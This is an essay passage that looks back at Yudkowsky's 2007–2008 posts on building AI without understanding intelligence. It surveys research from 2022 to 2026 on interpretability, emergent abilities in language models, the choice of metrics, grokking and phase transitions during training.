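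He then lists five ways people hope to build AI without understanding intelligence. They could run the best neural network algorithms on a computer as powerful as the brain, wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet, or enter enough common-sense facts for it to emerge from those. They could also duplicate a brain part by part, or evolve an AI as natural selection evolved us. Critics quoted this list against him in 2023, but his claims about it were fairly careful. He wrote that believing in such a plan is "not necessarily false", and that the last two would work eventually, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He did not say whether the other three would work.

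Yudkowsky's co-blogger, Robin Hanson, replied that some systems may just be a mass of details, and that the only way to master them is to master those details. Hanson's own forecasts were mixed. The day before, he had called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could create human-level intelligence. He also said that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of human knowledge, which text from the internet later supplied. When MinibearRex reposted the essay in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* in 2012, a reader objected that people can build things they don't understand.

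### Networks that worked

The reader was right, because companies have since built highly capable systems by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without anyone first producing a theory of intelligence. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (May 2026).

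Theory gave little guidance beforehand. One reader of "Artificial Addition" had pointed out that, according to the standard theory of learning, a machine must limit the complexity of its models to handle new cases. By that reasoning, a brain with about a trillion adjustable connections should memorise its experiences and learn nothing general from them. The reader saw this as a puzzle about brains, but it also applies to large artificial networks, which engineers got to work before anyone had solved the puzzle.

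Scale alone does not explain the successes either. *The New Associationism* (2026) credits them to networks with many layers, trained by backpropagation, a method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error. These networks also typically have a specialised form such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An engineer in 2008 would have learned little more from the advice "use a neural network" than from "use nonwood". Yudkowsky was right that the slogan left out the necessary insights, but these turned out to be about how to train networks, and people could reach them without knowing what intelligence is.

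*The world where LLMs are possible* (2023), a post by an admirer of "Artificial Addition", concedes that the parable has aged badly. Three of the plans it mocks are storing enough facts, learning the network of relations between them, and learning from the web, which together describe a large language model fairly well. According to the post, the mistake was using addition to stand for intelligence. Learning language in order to add is silly because language is far more complicated than addition. But language is plausibly a part of intelligence and simpler than the whole, which would make it a sensible place to start. The parable would have worked if intelligence were one simple principle from which language and everything else followed. The post suggests that Yudkowsky believed this, and says that language models are evidence against it, though not proof.

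LessWrong readers argued in 2023 about whether Yudkowsky had made a wrong forecast. Those who thought so said he had treated the lack of a theory as a barrier to building AI at all. One of them answered his remark about birds by citing the Montgolfier brothers, who thought smoke lifted their balloons. The lift came from heat, but the balloons flew anyway. The brothers had seen many things float and could test one design after another, and the people who built neural networks were in much the same position.

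Others replied that Yudkowsky had only attacked bad reasons for confidence in neural networks. Someone can reject the argument that a network will be intelligent because it resembles a brain in one respect, and still think that networks may well work. They also noted that when the man in the dialogue said neural networks solve problems, Yudkowsky did not deny it. He said that not understanding them was bad, which is a warning about safety. Someone added that he might have kept quiet about any optimism because he thought the method dangerous. That is possible, but he can't be credited with a prediction he didn't make.

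Gwern, an essayist who has written at length about scaling neural networks, thought the error was about timing and that nearly everybody had made it. In 2008 the most enthusiastic researchers had little better to show than prizes for reading handwritten digits. In Gwern's view, Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks can work, and mainly objected that they were too opaque to trust with great power. Another reader thought Gwern understated the progress made by then, since Geoffrey Hinton had given a lecture in 2007 on a network that learned from unlabelled images, which already looked like a major advance.

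Much of the disagreement comes from reading different posts. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* fits Gwern's account because it leaves open whether neural networks will succeed. *Artificial Addition* contradicts that account with a forecast that proved wrong: "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." Yudkowsky in effect withdrew the forecast a year later, when he accepted that blind evolution would work with enough computing power. Gradient descent is also a search that needs no understanding of intelligence. It has needed vast amounts of data and computation, but nothing like a computer the size of the Moon. He seems to have been most wrong about how much computing power such a search would need.

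### What there is to understand

In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the field has advanced by "growing" AIs and not by understanding intelligence, but they think people can understand it in principle. They argue that some common pattern must lie behind many different skills, because the brains that evolved to chip handaxes also designed nuclear reactors, whereas bees are good at building hives but cannot build dams. They compare intelligence to fire. Chemists know what fire is, even though nobody can predict which splinter of a burning log will become the first ember to float away.

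They are less hopeful about ChatGPT, which could stay hard to understand after decades of study because the machinery behind a single behaviour might occur in a thousand places. They think this would show only that one particular mind is messy. The handaxe argument is a good one against the idea that every skill needs its own principle, but it doesn't show that the common pattern is simple. The pattern might be a general way of learning, which someone could understand perfectly while knowing little about what a brain or a network has learned by it. Their position has also changed since 2007, when they thought building an AI required understanding. They now think understanding is needed to build one safely.

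Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, think there is no such mystery. People designed and built these networks, so they know each network's structure, its purpose and the mathematical function it is supposed to approximate. Experts understand pendulums and databases, even though nobody can predict everything those will do either. Guest et al. suspect that talk of black boxes helps to sell AI. They also ask why we should not understand thousands of units if we understand one.

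The computer scientist who blogs as kripken answered them with the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description. For a chess program, the top level is the task of playing chess, and the bottom level is the code and the chip. The middle level is the method, such as looking three moves ahead. An opponent who knows the method can prepare a threat that takes four moves, but can't learn the method from the task or the chip. Engineers choose a neural network's task and arithmetic, but the method comes from training.

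kripken answers the question about one unit and thousands by noting that a group of units can do things that no single unit can. Suppose that a unit has two inputs, adds the weights of those that are on, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. This unit cannot be made to fire only when exactly one input is on. It must not fire when both are off, so the threshold is at least zero. Each weight alone must exceed the threshold, but then their sum does too, and the unit also fires when both inputs are on. Three units can do it. One fires if at least one input is on, another fires if both are, and the last fires if the first does and the second doesn't. This behavior follows from the rule for a single unit, but one has to know the wiring and the weights to work it out.

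Even a complete wiring diagram may not be enough to explain behaviour. Brooks observed in 1991 that biologists had one for a worm with 302 neurons but still did not understand very well how its circuits control its behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites a definition of a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. Guest and colleagues are right that engineers know the parts and operations of a network. But researchers have to discover afterwards how training has organised those parts and operations to do a particular job, in a field called mechanistic interpretability.

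In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published such a discovery about addition. They traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

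Neither path could do this alone. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than five. Disabling the path for last digits should leave the answers roughly the right size but often ending in the wrong digit. The researchers tested explanations of this type by suppressing parts of the network and checking how its output changed. They also found that the model used the same memorised sums in text with no explicit addition, such as when it had to work out a journal's year of publication from the volume number.

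Nobody designed this adder, and it came from the sort of training that the parable made fun of. It is emergent in any of the milder senses of the word, but the two paths and how they combine are what explain its answers. That explanation does not cover why training produced these paths rather than the method taught in schools. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability research has mostly described what networks learn, and that much work remains on how and why they learn it. Like the people in the parable, the model could add but could not say how. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

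## "Emergent abilities" in large language models, 2022 to 2026

Researchers noticed that small language models could hardly add and that larger ones could, years before anyone traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They traced the idea to Anderson's "More Is Different".

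One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) scored close to zero, though the computation used to train them varied by several factors of ten. Scores climbed sharply at about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, the amount used to train the version with 13 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much computation before its scores climbed.

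Yudkowsky's demand, "Tell me what it isn't!", is easy to answer under this definition. In a comment quoted in Havlík's *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Wei and colleagues pointed out that many abilities improve smoothly with scale, some get worse, and others never rise above chance; the definition excludes all three kinds.

Yudkowsky also asked what the word lets anyone predict, and the definition does much worse on this question. It describes the shape of a curve and gives no cause. Wei and colleagues admitted that there were "few compelling explanations" for the curves. They recount the history of one test, Word in Context, in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did little better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault. Google later got above chance with PaLM, which had broadly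 the same design but 540 billion parameters. A suggestion in 2020 that the ability might be emergent would have been a reason to try a larger model, but no basis for predicting how large it had to be or whether it would work.

Abilities do not appear at a fixed model size. On 14 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason.

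### Jumps that come from the marking

A model can improve steadily and still seem to jump in ability if a test gives credit only for fully correct answers. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits, and the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99 as models get larger, the share of fully correct answers rises from about 0.1% to 11%, 60% and 90%, while the average number of correct digits rises only from 5 to 8, 9.5 and 9.9. A short test exaggerates the jump, because a model that is right once in a thousand times will probably score zero on a hundred questions.

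Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that researchers create most reported jumps by their choice of metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score.

Wei and colleagues had raised this worry themselves, and had found that small models were giving more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they thought it was an incomplete explanation at best, since jumps also occurred on tests where the model only has to choose an option. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing, because a model gets full marks if it gives the right option the highest probability and no marks otherwise. With two options, raising the right option's probability from 49% to 51% takes the model from no marks to full marks.

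They tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact marking, scores for longer answers jumped as model size increased. The scores improved smoothly when they marked the same answers by edit distance. This is the number of tokens (words or pieces of text) to add, delete or change to correct an answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact marking.

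They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. Exact match and multiple-choice marking accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand. That percentage is hard to interpret, because widely used metrics will account for many of the jumps whatever causes them. The re-marked arithmetic tests are better evidence, since only the metric changed.

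Schaeffer and colleagues also produced a jump deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

This explanation provides the kind of mechanism Yudkowsky asked for, since it can be used to predict how accuracy changes with the length of the answer. A model that gets 95% of digits right should get about 77% of five-digit answers right, but only 36% of twenty-digit ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that accuracy fell roughly this way, although digits are not really independent. The explanation doesn't show why *p* rises, or how high it will be in a future model.

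The 2023 paper leaves open whether language models can have emergent abilities, but Schaeffer went further in an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, saying there was no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts". His experiments do not test this, because they compare large models with small ones, not a model with its own components. An ability could grow smoothly with size and still depend on how the components work together, as the two paths in Claude's adder do.

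*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the practical objection that people often care about the strict metric. A program with one wrong line may be useless. Choosing a smooth metric after seeing the jump may also be hindsight, and it is unclear whether anyone could forecast the strict score from the smooth one. The forecast is easy for the ten-digit sum, where the strict score is *p*¹⁰, but no equally simple formula predicts whether a long program will run.

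### Thresholds that survive a smoother metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, thought that scores should be plotted against pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rather than against size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on twelve tests, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2.

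Du and colleagues repeated the exam questions with smoother metrics. The probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score, which measures the squared error in a model's probabilities, improved earlier, but they point out that this need not mean the models had become better at answering the questions. On questions with four options, each equally likely to be right, a model that always gives the first option a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, which is better because lower scores mean less error, but both models pick the right answer no more often than chance. A smooth fall towards 0.75 may only mean that a model has become less overconfident, so it is weak evidence against a threshold.

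This is a good reply to the claim that every jump comes from the choice of metric, but it covers only the exam questions, because Du and colleagues did not try smoother metrics on the word problems. They also found that once the loss fell below 2.2, scores began to climb gradually rather than jumping.

Du and colleagues then redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. Unlike the 2022 definition, theirs can be used to predict that a small model trained for long enough will match a larger one with the same loss. It cannot be used to predict the threshold for an ability that no model has shown. Even the figure of 2.2 means little outside their experiment, because loss depends on the training text and how the software splits it into tokens.

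According to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Sheng Lu and colleagues (2024) attributed supposedly emergent abilities to in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, and to extra training in following instructions. Larger models get predictably better at in-context learning. If this is right, many of the abilities should vanish when a model has had no such training and the prompt contains no examples, a prediction researchers can test by removing the examples. The explanation reduces many puzzling abilities to one, but it doesn't explain how models come to learn from examples.

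### A gradual cause of a sudden gain

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network small enough to work out completely. They trained it to add modulo 113, where totals start again from 0 on reaching 113, so 100 plus 20 makes 7. The training data contained 30% of all possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these but failed on the rest. Its score on unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

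Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network treats numbers as angles. It rotates by the first number, then by the second, and checks which answer would bring it back to the start. It does this at five frequencies because several wrong answers come close at any one of them, while the right answer fits all five. When the researchers removed these frequencies, the network's answers were no better than guesses, but removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

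They could then measure how much of this method was present at each stage of training. For the first 1,400 passes the network only memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400 it gradually built the rotations, with no visible improvement on unseen pairs. Performance on those pairs jumped afterwards, when weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers. The rotations remained because they need smaller weights than memorising does.

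This account identifies what to change in training, which the word "emergent" alone does not. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never went from memorising to generalising, and with enough training data the long delay between the two disappeared.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that it did not let them predict when the jump would come. They had to understand the finished network before they could measure its progress. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this as still typical.

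The review also covers a theory by Varma and colleagues (2023), in which the two methods compete under weight decay. Memorising requires larger weights with every extra example, whereas a general method requires the same size of weights for any number of examples. A network that has learned the general method should therefore go back to memorising if it is trained further on far fewer examples. Varma and colleagues predicted this odd result and then observed it. Of the work on sudden gains, theirs comes closest to what Yudkowsky wanted from an explanation.

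### Jumps during the training of language models

Addition modulo 113 is very different from language. In June 2026, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provided better evidence about language models. It examined Pythia, a family of public models, using five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten training runs of each size with different random starting weights. In one task, the model has to continue a sequence of numbers that has begun to repeat.

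The answer is a single token, so errors cannot multiply as they do in a ten-digit sum. Baherwani and colleagues also tracked a smooth metric, the probability of the right answer. This probability stayed very small for much of the training, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. Copies were saved every 1,000 steps for most of the 143,000-step training run.

The leap coincided with a change in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control which earlier tokens it draws on. Some heads had begun to pick out the previous token, and others the token to copy. The researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the leap and imposed them on the model from just before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. They had selected the heads with the largest effects, so some recovery was expected, but the experiment still shows that the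 earlier model was missing little besides these patterns.

The timing of the jump was random. Some smaller models never learned the task, but all models with at least 160 million parameters did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. An average over many runs can therefore rise smoothly even when every run jumps. Strict marking can cause the opposite error, making smooth improvement look like a jump. Baherwani and colleagues think that pretraining loss falls smoothly for the same reason, because it combines many small jumps.

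They then trained small transformers on cellular automata, where they knew which cells mattered because each new cell depended on just three neighbouring cells in the row before. The longer the rows were, the longer the models took to find those three, and with 512 cells in a row they made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right cells, the delay shrank to about 100 steps, however long the row was. This is a reason to expect abilities that depend on finding a few relevant words in a long text to appear late and suddenly. It is not yet known whether that holds for harder abilities, or for models with more than a billion parameters.

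Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, had already reported a sudden change in a model with only 3.6 million parameters, which they trained on Shakespeare letter by letter. The average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 letters to about 2.5, with no sign of a change in the loss. This is weaker evidence because a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so strict marking could have produced much of the change.

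Most writers now accept that the choice of metric explains some jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still introduces emergent abilities with the 2022 definition, but adds that researchers dispute how sudden they are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives two other possible causes: a transition that gets sharper as a system grows, as in percolation, or the formation of a new mechanism inside the network. By the book's standard, a claim of emergence is incomplete until someone specifies the series of models, the questions and the metric. Specifying these would have prevented some confusion in the field, because Wei's critics and defenders often plotted different things.

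### Emergence without a jump

Krakauer and colleagues, who work on complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, think the debate about jumps is mostly beside the point. By their reckoning, most of the about 100 papers surveyed in Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) equate emergence with a sudden appearance. They instead require a simpler high-level description that predicts the system's behaviour without its details, as the equations for flowing water do. A jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. For example, a program may suddenly start working when somebody adds its last loop, but its success is not emergent.

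They consider the evidence for language models suggestive but incomplete. One of their examples is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and seemed to have formed an internal picture of the board. A later study found something closer to a collection of separate rules of thumb, which would be a much less compact description.

Krakauer and colleagues' definition is the most demanding in this dispute, because anyone who calls something emergent has to produce the high-level quantities. Nanda's network seems to meet it. Five frequencies account for about 95% of the variation in its output, and one can use them to predict its answers while ignoring the individual weights. But the predictions come from the frequencies, and "emergent" only means that somebody has found them, much like "arises from" in the uses that Yudkowsky accepted. The definition is also less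 clear than it first appears. Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call a behaviour emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it, which might disqualify a network trained only on addition.

Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, also rejects the 2022 definition. He argues that if people had built only large models, the abilities would have arisen in the same way, even with no small models to compare them with. He thinks the abilities are emergent in something like Bedau's sense, because nobody can derive what a network will learn except by training it. He cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about 0.0000000001 had as much effect as replacing all the starting weights with new random values.

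A shortcut that revealed a network's abilities before training would refute this claim. The Pythia runs fit the claim only partly. The timing of the jump varied from run to run, but larger models reliably learned sooner on average, so some of the pattern is predictable even if a single run is not.

Havlík makes the stronger claim that explaining emergence through mechanisms is "not a satisfactory goal". He describes emergent phenomena in general as "brute empirical facts", and doubts that anyone could, even in principle, satisfactorily deduce from a description of each neuron how a network generalises. Nanda and colleagues came close to doing this for a network with 512 neurons, although only after it had finished training. Havlík may be right about networks with billions of weights, but Yudkowsky objected in 2007 to accepting emergent phenomena as brute facts, and a researcher who had accepted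 modular addition that way would have had no reason to look for the rotations.
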